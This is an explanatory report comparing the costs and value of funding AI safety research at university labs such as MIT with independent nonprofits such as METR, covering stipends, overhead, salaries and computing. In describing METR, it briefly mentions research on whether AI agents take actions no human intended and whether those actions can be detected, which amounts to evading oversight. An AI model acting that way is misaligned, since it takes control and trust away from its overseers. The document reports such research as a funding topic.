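# University labs or independent nonprofits: the cost-effectiveness of funding AI safety research

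## What a funder is choosing between

AI safety research is technical work that aims to make artificial intelligence more trustworthy rather than more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) divides it into four areas: assessing the harm a system could do, building systems that meet a specification, monitoring systems and intervening while they run, and preparing society for failures and misuse. A large part of the field is called alignment, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as the attempt to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human control.

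Frontier companies (those that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) do a lot of AI safety research themselves. A donor who wants more of it done elsewhere has two main options, a university lab or an independent nonprofit. A university lab is a research group led by a professor. PhD students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts who have finished a PhD) do most of the work, and the university holds the grants. An independent nonprofit is a charitable research organization outside universities and AI companies that employs its own researchers. A year of a student's time usually costs the donor less than a year of a nonprofit scientist's, but it is harder to determine whether the donor's money also achieves more at the university.

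### How a university lab works

In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Scott Aaronson announced a grant to build up a group of students and postdocs at the University of Texas at Austin. The grant was recommended by Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. According to its partner foundation, Good Ventures, the university receives $1,650,000 over three years. Aaronson leads the research, but the university holds the money and employs the people.

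Aaronson picked the topics, which include interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), cryptographic backdoors, and how models behave on data unlike their training data. He also offered the group as a "consulting shop" for anyone working on alignment who had a problem in theoretical computer science. Professors expect this latitude. The American Association of University Professors' *1940 Statement of Principles* entitles teachers to "full freedom in research". A funder can choose the professor and agree on a subject, but has little say over the work from month to month.

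Hiring a postdoc can be faster than recruiting a PhD student. Aaronson asked would-be postdocs to email a CV, some publications and two letters of recommendation, and offered to start them within months. PhD students have to apply to the department. According to UT Austin's *Apply*, applications are due in mid-December, the department compares all of the year's applicants with one another and decides by early spring, and students can start only in the autumn. A professor who receives a grant in May can take on a student already in the department, but a new student recruited for the project would arrive about fifteen months later.

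Most PhD students at UT Austin receive support for their first five years through fellowships, teaching assistantships and research assistantships, according to UT Austin's *Cost & Aid*. Individual professors appoint the research assistants, one semester at a time. So a three-year grant covers part of a PhD, and someone else may well pay for the rest.

Equipment ownership matters little to a group of theorists, but it matters more to a group that buys its own computing hardware. Under UT Austin's *Handbook of Business Procedures*, the university owns whatever it buys with its own money, while the terms of the award determine who owns what it buys with a private donor's money. *HBP Part 16.4. Removal of Equipment from the Inventory* requires the property manager's approval before a departing professor can take university equipment. The University of Michigan's *Transfer and Disposition of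 Research Equipment* is stricter. Michigan releases equipment it owns if the grant is moving too, the department no longer needs the items and the new employer will take them. If the grant has ended or is staying behind, Michigan wants compensation. A donor who is backing a particular researcher would do well to settle equipment ownership and transfer in the grant agreement.

### How an independent nonprofit works

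METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, as well as policy staff. METR employs them directly and sets the research agenda itself, and none of them needs the work to form a thesis. For years it mostly measured what agents could do on a computer. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect those actions.

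METR has no annual intake either. Its notices on the job board Hirebase included an open-ended invitation to send a CV, with work tests and interviews for people who looked like a fit. Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that checking the AI companies' safety arguments requires staff who might otherwise work at those companies, so METR has to compete with them directly for talent.

A nonprofit usually owns the equipment it buys and keeps it when a researcher leaves. METR also relies on AI companies for access to their models and a significant quantity of free tokens, the units of text by which they measure use. It takes no money from these companies and is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office.

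The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes independent nonprofits as aiming to work faster than universities, without the commercial pressure that companies face. (Coefficient Giving largely funds Transformer.) Nonprofits are also less permanent than universities. When a grant ends, a tenured professor still has a job and the students still have a department, whereas a nonprofit that fails to renew its grants has to cut staff.

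Donors usually commit funding for less time than a PhD takes. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance put its usual first grant at $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with renewal if the work went well. Some commitments are longer. Open Philanthropy recommended $11,955,246 over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, but that was a renewal, and their relationship dated back to 2016.

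### Project grants, general support and the next dollar

A project grant pays for a specified piece of work, while general support is money that an organization may spend on its own priorities. In the governance call, Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for general support because those requests are broader and more complicated to assess, and it looked for plans that closely resembled the applicant's past successes.

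Two grants from Open Philanthropy's published list illustrate the difference. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign received $615,000 for work on zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits, a cryptographic way to prove a claim about a system without revealing its secrets. Epoch AI, an independent research organization, received $4,132,488 in general support. Universities often get project grants and nonprofits often get general support, but funders don't have to divide grants this way. Open Philanthropy counted a lab inside a university as an "organization" that could seek general support. Its *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety (2025), which offered grants of roughly $50,000 to $5 million, included start-up packages for professors opening a new lab and allowed nonprofits to apply for a single project of six months to two years. A donor who compares a narrow university project with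 unrestricted money for a nonprofit is therefore comparing two forms of grant as well as two institutions, and may credit the institution with results that came from the freedom to spend.

The average value of a dollar is everything an organization has achieved divided by everything it has spent. Donors control only the next dollar, though, and its value (which economists call marginal value) is what changes if the organization's budget grows a little.

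The Alignment Project, a grant program run by UK AISI, announced its first 60 awards along with new money from partners. OpenAI, one of the contributors, said its contribution increased the number of already-vetted projects the round could fund, without creating a new program or selection process. The value of that contribution depends on the proposals that would otherwise have fallen just below the funding line, since the best of the 60 would have been funded anyway. Reviewers presumably ranked those marginal proposals lower, but someone had already paid for the search and review, so the added money went directly to research. Each added dollar could therefore be worth more or less than the average dollar in the round.

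The same question applies to a single institution. A professor with a strong record may have no time to supervise a seventh student. The nonprofit FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. A later donor needs to know what FAR.AI would do with more money, which can't be learned from its past papers.

### Value per dollar

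These considerations fit into one formula:

> **Value per dollar = (research time × quality × relevance × share that would not otherwise happen + training benefits + legitimacy benefits) ÷ cost to this funder**

Research time is the number of researcher-years the grant pays for. Quality compares a year of this researcher's work with a year of an experienced scientist's. Relevance is how much an hour on the topic helps the funder's aim, compared with an hour on a reference topic. The formula counts only the share of the work that would not otherwise happen, because another donor might have paid for it or the same people might have done it anyway. Training benefits are the value of what researchers do later because of what they learned on the grant, and legitimacy benefits come from the trust that scientists, officials and the public place in the results. The formula adds these two at the end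 because a grant can produce them even when the research itself achieves little. They too should include only what the grant changed.

The denominator is the cost to *this* funder. That cost falls if a teaching appointment pays for a student's fourth year or a company provides free tokens. Whether the total cost to society also falls depends on how those resources would otherwise have been used.

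This example applies the formula to three imaginary grants of $600,000, with all figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The unit of value is one year of an experienced scientist's work, on exactly the topic the funder wants, that would not have happened without the grant. The "broad" lab grant supports a professor's existing program, only part of which concerns safety. The "targeted" lab grant pays another professor's students to work on a safety problem they probably would not have chosen otherwise.

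| | Broad lab grant | Nonprofit grant | Targeted lab grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per researcher-year | $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Researcher-years | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Quality | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Relevance | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Share that would not otherwise happen | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Research value (product of the four rows above) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Training and legitimacy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
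| Total value | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| **Value per $1 million** | **1.5** | **2.5** | **3.5** |

The broad lab grant buys three times as many researcher-years as the nonprofit grant but yields three-fifths of the value. The targeted lab grant funds researchers of the same cost and quality as the broad one, and it yields clearly more value than the nonprofit grant.

Leaving training and legitimacy aside, a researcher who costs a third as much as another is the better buy if a year of their work is worth more than a third as much. Quality, relevance and the share of the work that would not otherwise happen multiply together, so a 30 percent shortfall in each reduces the relative value of a year's work to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, which eliminates almost all of the price advantage.

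The ranking is also fragile. If other donors were ready to fund the nonprofit, so that its share fell from 0.7 to below 0.4, even the broad lab grant would rank above it. Training and legitimacy benefits would have to triple for the broad grant to match the nonprofit through them alone.

### Why the comparison is between particular grants

In the table, the two lab grants average 2.5 per million dollars, the same as the nonprofit. A donor who knew only the averages would miss that one lab grant is worth more than twice as much as the other. The numbers are fictitious, but real grants to university groups vary enough to make the pattern plausible. Open Philanthropy recommended $30,000 over three years to support Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group, about $10,000 a year, while CHAI's five-year grant comes to about $2.4 million a year. The University of Waterloo's *Professors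 Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years for a project on AI agents. The size of a grant doesn't measure its value, but this range suggests that a university grant can fund anything from some extra expenses to a whole research center.

Grants also differ in how much they change the research. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over four years to Princeton University so that two PhD students in optimization could explore moving to alignment. The students were already in graduate school, and the grant was a bet that their work would become more relevant to AI safety. Other gifts may change only how the work is labeled. A commenter called Steven, replying to the forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety*, argued that paying for a named professor's project is very different from endowing a professorship in AI safety.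 Steven suspected that universities would spend an endowment on whatever their professors were going to do anyway and work the words "AI safety" into the press release. Although Steven offered no data for this, funders do need to estimate how much their money would change the research. Steven advised deciding case by case, according to the person and the project.

The two types also overlap. The ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* reports $1,000,000 for a new group leader at a research institute in Tübingen that has close academic ties but is not quite a university or an independent nonprofit like METR. The $30,000 for Hadfield-Menell's group went through a nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. According to CHAI's *Our People*, the same nonprofit employs the executive assistant of CHAI's best-known professor, Stuart Russell,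 and the center's researchers are not all students; one is a software engineer with more than two decades of experience. Adam Gleave, a former PhD student at the center, later founded FAR.AI.

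## What a year of research costs in each place

In the imaginary grants above, a student cost $100,000 a year and a nonprofit researcher cost $300,000. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a PhD student costs a donor about $98,000 a year, close to the figure in the example. A new researcher at METR costs more than in the example, about $395,000 a year even at the bottom of METR's advertised pay range. Neither figure includes computing, which can be a large expense in either place.

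### A PhD student

MIT, where Hadfield-Menell's group works, is one of the more expensive universities, but it publishes almost every rate that goes into a budget. Its *FAQ* on stipends lists a stipend of $51,226 for doctoral research assistants in 2025–26. For 2026–27, Darmofal's *AY2027 Stipend Levels* announced a 3 percent raise for students on fellowships, to $52,764. MIT was still negotiating research assistants' pay for that year with the student union at the time, and the budget below assumes that they get the same amount.

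MIT's *Schedule of Fees 2026-2027* (2026) lists tuition at $33,360 a term, or $66,720 for fall and spring. According to MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026), the university covers 55 percent of a research assistant's tuition when a professor brings in the funding, whether as a sponsored award or a gift. That leaves $30,024 for the donor. MIT also pays the student's $5,148 health insurance premium. For students working on a thesis, MIT's central budget covers summer tuition, which has a list price of $23,055 and is not included in the table.

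American professors usually draw a salary for nine months and can charge part of their summer salary to grants. Federal health grants pay at most $228,000 a year toward anyone's salary, according to VCU's *School of Medicine (SOM) Proposal Budgeting Tools & Standards*. This budget uses that limit as a stand-in for an MIT professor's pay, which makes one month's salary $19,000. Benefits add 27.2 percent under MIT's *FY27 Provisional Employee Benefit (EB) and Vacation Accrual (VA) Rates*, for a total of $24,168. If four students' budgets share one summer month, each includes $6,042.

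| One PhD student at MIT, 2026–27 | Full price | Donor pays | MIT pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend, 12 months | $52,764 | $52,764 | $0 |
| Tuition, fall and spring | $66,720 | $30,024 | $36,696 |
| Health insurance | $5,148 | $0 | $5,148 |
| Share of professor's summer pay | $6,042 | $6,042 | $0 |
| Overhead | $36,460 | $8,883 | $27,577 |
| **Total** | **$167,134** | **$97,713** | **$69,421** |

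The overhead row compares the rate MIT charges the federal government with the most that Coefficient Giving will pay.

Stipends at other leading universities are similar, but tuition differs a lot. Harvard SEAS's *Funding & Scholarship* page gives engineering PhD students' stipend as $4,330 a month, or $51,960 a year. UC Irvine, a public university, puts a graduate student's tuition, fees and health insurance for 2026–27 at $23,682, plus $15,102 for students from outside California (UC Irvine, 2025). According to UC Davis' *Contract Highlights*, a University of California contract that runs to the end of 2029 raises minimum pay for student researchers by 6 percent a year.

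The engineering school at the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) is much cheaper. UAB's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026) gives a minimum of $50,588 for a PhD student, which covers a $30,000 stipend and $20,588 for tuition and health insurance. With 10 percent overhead, the total is $55,647. The Center for AI Safety's model, which compares the cost of a student with that of a scientist, uses $50,000 a year for the student, much closer to UAB's cost than to MIT's.

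Grants can be smaller than a full budget. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for two Princeton students over four years, or $62,500 per student-year. That would cover an MIT stipend and little else, so someone other than the donor was presumably paying for part of those students' time.

### How universities calculate overhead

Research projects share electricity, library subscriptions, payroll staff and buildings. Working out how much of each belongs to a particular project would be tedious, so universities charge a percentage. *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, a brief for the National Education Association, a teachers' union, explains how they arrive at this rate for federal grants. The facilities part of the rate covers buildings, equipment depreciation, utilities and libraries, and each university negotiates its own. The administrative part covers things like personnel offices, purchasing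 and compliance, and the government has capped it at 26 percent since the 1990s.

MIT's rate for most federal agencies is 62 percent, according to its *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. Because administration is capped at 26 points, at least 36 of those 62 points must be for facilities. UC Berkeley's rate is 60.5 percent, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *Contracts & Grants* page, and Virginia Commonwealth University's (VCU's) is 55.25 percent.

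It is easy to misread these percentages. A 62 percent rate doesn't mean that 62 cents of each grant dollar go to overhead. The university adds 62 cents to each dollar of eligible direct costs, so overhead is at most 62/162, or 38 percent, of the total. Some direct costs are also exempt. The usual base, called modified total direct costs, excludes equipment, tuition and the part of each subgrant above $25,000, as Sacramento State (2026) explains. For the MIT student, the base is the stipend plus the professor's pay:

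> ($52,764 + $6,042) × 0.62 = $36,460

That is 41 percent of the grant's $88,830 in direct costs. A postdoc has no tuition to exempt, so nearly everything a grant spends on one counts toward the base.

### What donors pay instead

The university negotiates its rate with the government, but a private donor can offer whatever terms it likes. Carnegie Mellon's *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies* (2023) lists the indirect cost rates that dozens of US foundations would pay universities, most of them between 0 and 20 percent. The Keck Foundation paid nothing toward indirect costs, the Gates Foundation up to 10 percent and the MacArthur Foundation up to 29 percent. Federal agencies tried to impose a 15 percent rate in 2025, but *Hot Issues in Federal Grants Management* (2026), from the research administrators' association SRAI, reported that negotiated rates remained in effect.

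Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' indirect costs, meaning general operating and administrative expenses that don't belong to a specific project, to 10 percent of total direct costs. In its worked example, an applicant can request $110 with $10 of indirect costs, because the other $100 is direct. A $100 request with the same $10 would exceed the limit, because $10 is about 11 percent of the remaining $90. Indirect costs can therefore make up at most one-eleventh of a grant, or $90,909 of a $1 million grant.

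Other funders calculate their percentages on different costs. In Carnegie Mellon's list, Schmidt Futures allowed indirect costs of 10 percent of the *total* grant, so it would have accepted the $100 request that Coefficient Giving rejects. The Simons Foundation allowed 20 percent but excluded tuition and equipment from the calculation. For the MIT student, the maximum indirect costs are $11,761 on Simons's terms and $8,883 on Coefficient Giving's. The gap is much smaller than the rates suggest because Coefficient Giving's percentage also applies to tuition.

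The definition also allows some staff costs to be classified either way, depending on how the work is assigned. A lab manager who works only on the funded project is a direct cost, but one who works for the whole department is overhead. Some foundations encourage applicants to budget such costs as direct. The Grable Foundation, also on Carnegie Mellon's list, paid no overhead but would consider administrative expenses that an applicant could justify as part of the project.

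Coefficient Giving says its limit on indirect costs is non-negotiable for universities. It typically allows other organizations 15 percent and invites them to raise concerns. Universities have higher negotiated rates, but they can also draw on tuition and perhaps an endowment, whereas a nonprofit that depends on grants must use them to cover its rent. General support largely avoids this problem. Giving What We Can's *Policy on indirect costs* (2022), which governs a donation platform, applies a 10 percent limit to grants for a particular project but not to grants for an organization's entire operations.

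### Grants that arrive as gifts

Coefficient Giving usually recommends grants for others to pay. The money comes from donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor suggests grants) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust, or from affiliated bodies such as the Good Ventures Foundation. The university then receives the money from a charity and may record it as a gift or a sponsored award.

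A gift usually comes with fewer obligations than a sponsored award, and a university may have different overhead rules for gifts. But the conditions on the money matter more than whether it is called a gift. If a Coefficient Giving grant is restricted to a project, the recipient must return unspent money or ask for an extension, which makes the grant look more like a sponsored award. A professor may want to ask the university how it will classify the money before finalizing a budget.

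At MIT, the tuition subsidy is the same for gifts and sponsored awards if a professor brings in the money, but Institute-level programs that use gifts must budget for full tuition. On the assumptions above, a student in such a program would cost a donor $138,079 a year instead of $97,713. A $1 million gift would therefore fund about ten student-years through a professor and about seven through the program. MIT's own start-up packages for new professors must also budget for full tuition, so a donor making a start-up grant there, of the kind Open Philanthropy offered in 2025, should check in advance which rule applies.

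Some donors bypass the university's accounts by giving to a nonprofit instead. For example, $30,000 for Hadfield-Menell's group went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. This works for expenses that a nonprofit can pay directly, but it would be an awkward way to pay a PhD student, whose stipend and tuition discount depend on a university appointment.

### Who pays the difference

The donor in the table pays 58 percent of the full price of a PhD student. For each dollar from the donor, MIT contributes another 71 cents in discounts and unrecovered overhead. The main financial argument for funding university labs is that the donor gets a researcher, a supervisor and a building while the university pays a large part of the bill.

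MIT's central budget used to pay for most of the tuition subsidy, but MIT now gives each of its schools a fixed sum, and the schools and departments make up the rest. The fixed sums for fiscal 2026 were 4 percent below the previous year's subsidy, and MIT plans further reductions through fiscal 2028, when it will reconsider the arrangement. *Re* (2026), a letter to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, attributed the strain partly to an increase in the tax on endowment income from 1.4 to 8 percent. Professors still get their 55 percent subsidy, but a donor planning a five-year grant can't be sure they will still get it in the last year.

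NEA lists several reasons universities accept underfunded grants: they hope for further funding, compete for good researchers, have a research mission and want to keep labs running between larger grants. A professor who can't accept a prestigious award at one university might move to another that allows it.

Universities don't always accept a low overhead rate, however. Many require a waiver, for which the department must justify the rate and show that the university can support the project without full overhead. A grant for two theorists who need only desks is easier to approve than one for a group that needs a machine room. A small college without an endowment has less money to make up the difference. State law can also restrict how a university covers the shortfall. California lets its public universities use state money to cover unrecovered federal overhead, but South Dakota prohibits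 the use of state funds or tuition for overhead, and NEA reports that the stricter kind of rule is more common. A published limit that applies to every university probably helps a professor get approval, since the administration can't hope to negotiate a better rate.

A university can also absorb only so many capped grants. One or two postdocs in an existing building add little to its costs. If safety research grew enough to need another floor, someone would have to pay for it, and 10 percent would cover little of the cost. So the subsidy is more reliable for a donor adding a student to an established group than for one trying to build a large center.

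### Postdocs and cheaper locations

A postdoc costs more than a student in salary but nothing in tuition. UAB's minimum postdoc salary is $56,400, and benefits add $14,833, for a total of $71,233, or $78,356 with 10 percent overhead. VCU charges 38.7 percent of salary for postdoc benefits, compared with 26.3 percent at UAB, so a postdoc on the same salary would cost $78,227 there before overhead.

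Where tuition is high, a postdoc may cost no more than a student. An MIT student's stipend and the donor's part of the tuition come to $82,788. At MIT's benefit rate, that would pay for a postdoc on a salary of about $65,000. MIT postdocs may well earn more, but each extra $10,000 of salary costs the donor only about $14,000, including benefits and capped overhead. The university recovers even less of its costs on a postdoc. On direct costs of $71,233, a 62 percent rate would bring in $44,164 in overhead, but the cap limits it to $7,123.

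Nonprofits can also hire in cheaper places. A US nonprofit's tax filing on the data site Siviq lists 18 people doing research in Europe at a cost of $336,070, or about $18,700 each, less than one-fifth of the cost of a student at MIT. This average is a poor basis for a budget because the form counts contractors along with employees, so some of the 18 may have worked only a few weeks. The form also gives only the region, not the country, and pay is much higher in Zurich than in Belgrade. The filing does show that an American nonprofit can employ researchers overseas without an office there, whereas a PhD student generally has to live near the university.

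### A researcher at a nonprofit

An organization's total spending divided by its number of researchers gives a rough cost per researcher-year, including managers, rent, events and all other expenses. Income would be the wrong figure to use because it can differ widely from spending in a given year. In 2024, METR received $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI safety, received only $22,100 that year and spent $2.92 million, drawing on money from earlier years, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

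METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, or $329,381 for each of the 25 technical staff listed on its website in late 2026. The true cost per person is probably higher, because METR may have had fewer technical staff in 2024 or may have increased its spending since then. Salaries and executive pay made up only half of the 2024 spending. The other half included benefits and other expenses, some of which would not rise with one more hire.

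Redwood's cost per researcher is harder to estimate, because US tax forms list the number of people an organization employed during the year without separating researchers from other staff. Excluding a $250,000 grant to Constellation, a program it had spun off, Redwood spent about $2.67 million. That would be $334,000 per researcher if it had eight and $267,000 if it had ten. Individual pay is similar. Redwood's chief scientist earned $323,000 in 2024, according to Lucido Data, which republishes tax filings. A technical employee who left in July received $146,000, equivalent to about $250,000 for a full year.

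A single year's ratio of spending to headcount would be close to meaningless for FAR.AI. Siviq reports that FAR.AI's spending rose from $2.8 million in 2023 to $8.6 million in 2024. With growth that fast, many of the staff at the end of the year have worked there for only part of it, so dividing by the final headcount understates the cost per researcher. FAR.AI also supports research by other people, and the average would include those costs.

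A donor who wants to pay for one more researcher needs a current salary instead. In 2024, METR advertised a research scientist job at $158,000 to $365,000. In 2026, it advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* at $286,000 to $503,000. The jobs are not identical, but the middle of the range rose by about half in two years. METR describes its base salaries on its *Careers* page as competitive with those at top AI labs, and frontier companies have been raising theirs.

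The table below adds payroll taxes and benefits at an assumed 20 percent of salary and indirect costs at Coefficient Giving's typical 15 percent.

| One new researcher at METR, 2026 | Bottom of range | Middle of range |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $286,000 | $394,500 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits (assumed) | $57,200 | $78,900 |
| Indirect costs at 15% | $51,480 | $71,010 |
| **Total** | **$394,680** | **$544,410** |

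It is unclear whether 15 percent is enough. METR has seven operations staff for its 25 technical staff, or 0.28 for each. If an operations employee cost $150,000, each researcher's share would be $42,000, leaving about $9,500 of the lower allowance for rent, accounting and insurance, which is tight for an office in Berkeley. But tax filings suggest that small research nonprofits don't spend much on management. Redwood spent $275,139 on it in 2024, equal to 10 percent of its program spending, according to Siviq. The nonprofit with 18 people in Europe spent 14 percent on management and fundraising together. These categories don't exactly match a funder's definition of indirect costs, since an organization can count researchers' office space as a program expense.

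METR is also at the expensive end because it competes with frontier companies for staff. A nonprofit that does conceptual work or hires people straight from university could pay much less. The same calculation gives $345,000 at Redwood's annualized $250,000 for a technical employee.

### Are students really cheap?

On these figures, employing a METR researcher at the bottom of the pay range for one year costs as much as funding an MIT student for four. But students also take courses, and many teach, while METR's staff do neither, so a year of enrollment includes less than a year of research.

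Harvard SEAS expects its students to finish in four to six years, with support that includes teaching as well as research. Suppose a PhD takes five years, coursework takes up half of the first two, and teaching takes up half of one later year. That leaves 3.5 years of research. A donor who paid for all five years would spend $488,565, or about $140,000 per year of research. If the department paid for the half-year of teaching, as it often would, the donor would spend about $126,000 per year of research.

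UAB's budget sheet counts a fully funded PhD student as half of a full-time employee, which doubles the cost of a year of full-time student work to $101,176 before overhead. By that measure the postdoc, at $71,233, is cheaper. But the half-time figure is partly an accounting convention. Students on research appointments generally spend much of their remaining time on a thesis, and if the thesis is on the funder's topic, the funder gets that work too. If it is on another topic, the half-time figure is more accurate.

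| How to count an MIT student's time | Cost to donor per full research year | METR's lowest cost is |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is research | $97,713 | 4.0 times as much |
| 3.5 years of research in a five-year PhD | $139,590 | 2.8 times as much |
| Half of it is research | $195,426 | 2.0 times as much |

Students therefore remain cheaper on every count, but their advantage shrinks by half. By the earlier formula, to be equally cost-effective, a year of student research has to be worth a quarter as much as a year of a METR researcher's work on the first row and half as much on the last. A donor who supports a student from the third year onward, after courses are over, pays close to the first-row cost.

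Supervision costs more than the grant budget shows. If a professor spends two hours of a 40-hour week on each student, each student takes 5 percent of the professor's time. At the salary and benefit rates above, that time costs about $14,500 a year, of which the grant pays $6,042. The donor doesn't pay the rest, but the professor's time still limits how many students the donor can fund, since ten students would need 20 hours a week. Junior staff at nonprofits also need supervision, and the donor pays its full cost because the manager's salary is part of the organization's spending.

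### Cost to the donor and cost to society

The $69,421 that MIT contributes is probably more than society gives up. More than half of it is a discount on a list price. A fourth-year student who takes no courses doesn't use $66,720 worth of teaching, and MIT might never have found anyone to pay that price for the place. Most of the cost of running the building would also be the same without the extra student. The exception is a department with a fixed number of places, where a student working on AI safety takes the place of one working on something else. Society then gives up whatever that other student would have done.

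Students also bear part of the cost. Someone who could earn METR's lowest advertised salary gives up about $233,000 a year by accepting an MIT stipend. The typical student gives up less, because few new PhD students could get that job and they receive training in return. Still, stipends are low partly because students accept low pay now in the hope of a better career later.

Prices at nonprofits also misstate what research costs society. They understate it when AI companies give METR free tokens, which don't appear in any donor's budget. METR's salaries overstate it. When METR has to outbid a frontier company for a researcher, some of the extra pay is a transfer from donors to the researcher. The cost to society is the work the researcher would otherwise have done.

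A donor with a fixed budget should start from the price it will pay, because every dollar MIT contributes frees a dollar for the donor to spend elsewhere. That price is the whole cost only if the donor places no value on what MIT would otherwise have done with its money. A donor who thought the displaced work was half as valuable as the safety research could add half of MIT's contribution to the price. The student would then cost about $132,000 a year instead of $98,000, and METR's cheapest new researcher would cost three times as much as the student instead of four.

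## Computing power, engineers and access to models

The stipends and salaries above pay for a researcher's time. An experiment on a language model also needs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run these models, and someone to write and maintain the software. Experiments on the strongest models also need access that only a frontier company can sell or grant. A shortage of any of these can waste the others. For the same stipend, a student who waits two days for GPUs before every one-day run finishes a third as many runs as one who never waits.

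### Computing at universities

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions how much computing they could use for one project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster 3 out of 5 or lower, and one respondent reported waits of up to two or three days. The survey reached respondents through Twitter, Slack channels and word of mouth, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

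The same researchers measured what such hardware can do. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. On four A100s, data-center GPUs that cost about $19,000 each in 2024, training it would take 41 days with standard settings and 18 with well-chosen ones. A version seven times larger would take 170 days even with the best settings. So a typical academic can train a small model from scratch or adapt a larger existing one, but can't build anything close to a frontier model. Because the drop from 41 days to 18 came entirely from better software settings, someone who knows how to find them adds about as much as a second four-GPU machine, which would have cost $85,000.

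Later data look similar. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined conference papers from 2022 to 2024 with a survey of 229 first authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Papers tend to understate the hardware used. Where the researchers could compare survey answers with the published papers, 46 percent of authors had used more GPUs than their paper reported, and 15 percent had used fewer.

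*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing, up to 2025. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36 percent used one or two and only 11.7 percent used nine or more. Chips improved a lot, and the median paper's hardware was almost 14 times as powerful in 2025 as in 2020, roughly equal to four A100s. These figures include papers from companies, which tend to use more computing power.

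Computing power also varies between universities. In May 2026, the University of Chicago's computer science department had 158 GPUs on its shared cluster, but only 14 were H100s, the most powerful type listed (UChicago CS, *AI Cluster*). Harvard's Kempner Institute (2024) planned one of the largest academic AI clusters in the world, able to run projects across hundreds of GPUs, with its own software engineers. The gap may be growing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year, while it barely changed at the 25th.

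More hardware doesn't seem to make papers much more influential. In the language-processing data, the top fifth of papers by GPU capacity accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the capacity but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After adjustment for topic, year and venue, a tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in citations. That is mildly reassuring for university labs, but fewer than two-fifths of the papers gave enough detail to include. The data also omit experiments that nobody could afford to run, which are the ones a safety funder would worry about.

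### What fellowships spend on computing

Fellowship programs' published budgets indicate how much computing they think a safety researcher needs. MATS is a nonprofit program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors from AI companies and nonprofits. Its winter 2027 technical tracks offer up to $16,000 a month for computing, two and a half times the $6,400 monthly stipend. Anthropic's four-month fellowship offers about $15,000 a month for computing.

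| | Computing per researcher per month |
|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | about $4,300 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $8,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | up to $16,000 |
| Anthropic fellows | about $15,000 |
| Four A100s, bought in 2024 and used for five years | about $1,400 |

The last row excludes the cost of electricity and of staff to run the machine. Even so, owning hardware costs much less than these budgets for anyone who can keep it in use. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that an eight-A100 machine costs under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But an owned machine can't run a frontier company's model, and its owner can't temporarily add capacity for the month before a deadline.

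Computing budgets of this size narrow the price gap between students and METR researchers. At $16,000 a month, computing costs $192,000 a year, about twice what a donor pays for an MIT student. With Coefficient Giving's usual overhead, a student and the computing cost about $309,000, while METR's cheapest new researcher with the same computing costs about $615,000. The researcher therefore costs twice as much as the student, compared with four times as much without computing. If only half of the student's time is research, the ratio is about 1.5 to 1. Students are therefore much cheaper mainly for research that needs little computing, or in labs where somebody else pays for it. Free tokens shift the comparison further in METR's favor.

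### Which research needs what

| Kind of research | What it needs besides people | Can a university do it at full strength? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Very little | Yes |
| Experiments on small open models | One to eight GPUs | Yes |
| Experiments on the strongest models through paid interfaces | Money for tokens and permission to use the service | Yes, if the grant covers tokens |
| Training or dissecting large open models | Dozens or hundreds of GPUs, and engineers | At a few universities |
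| Work on unreleased models or a company's internal safeguards | The company's cooperation | Only with a company as partner |

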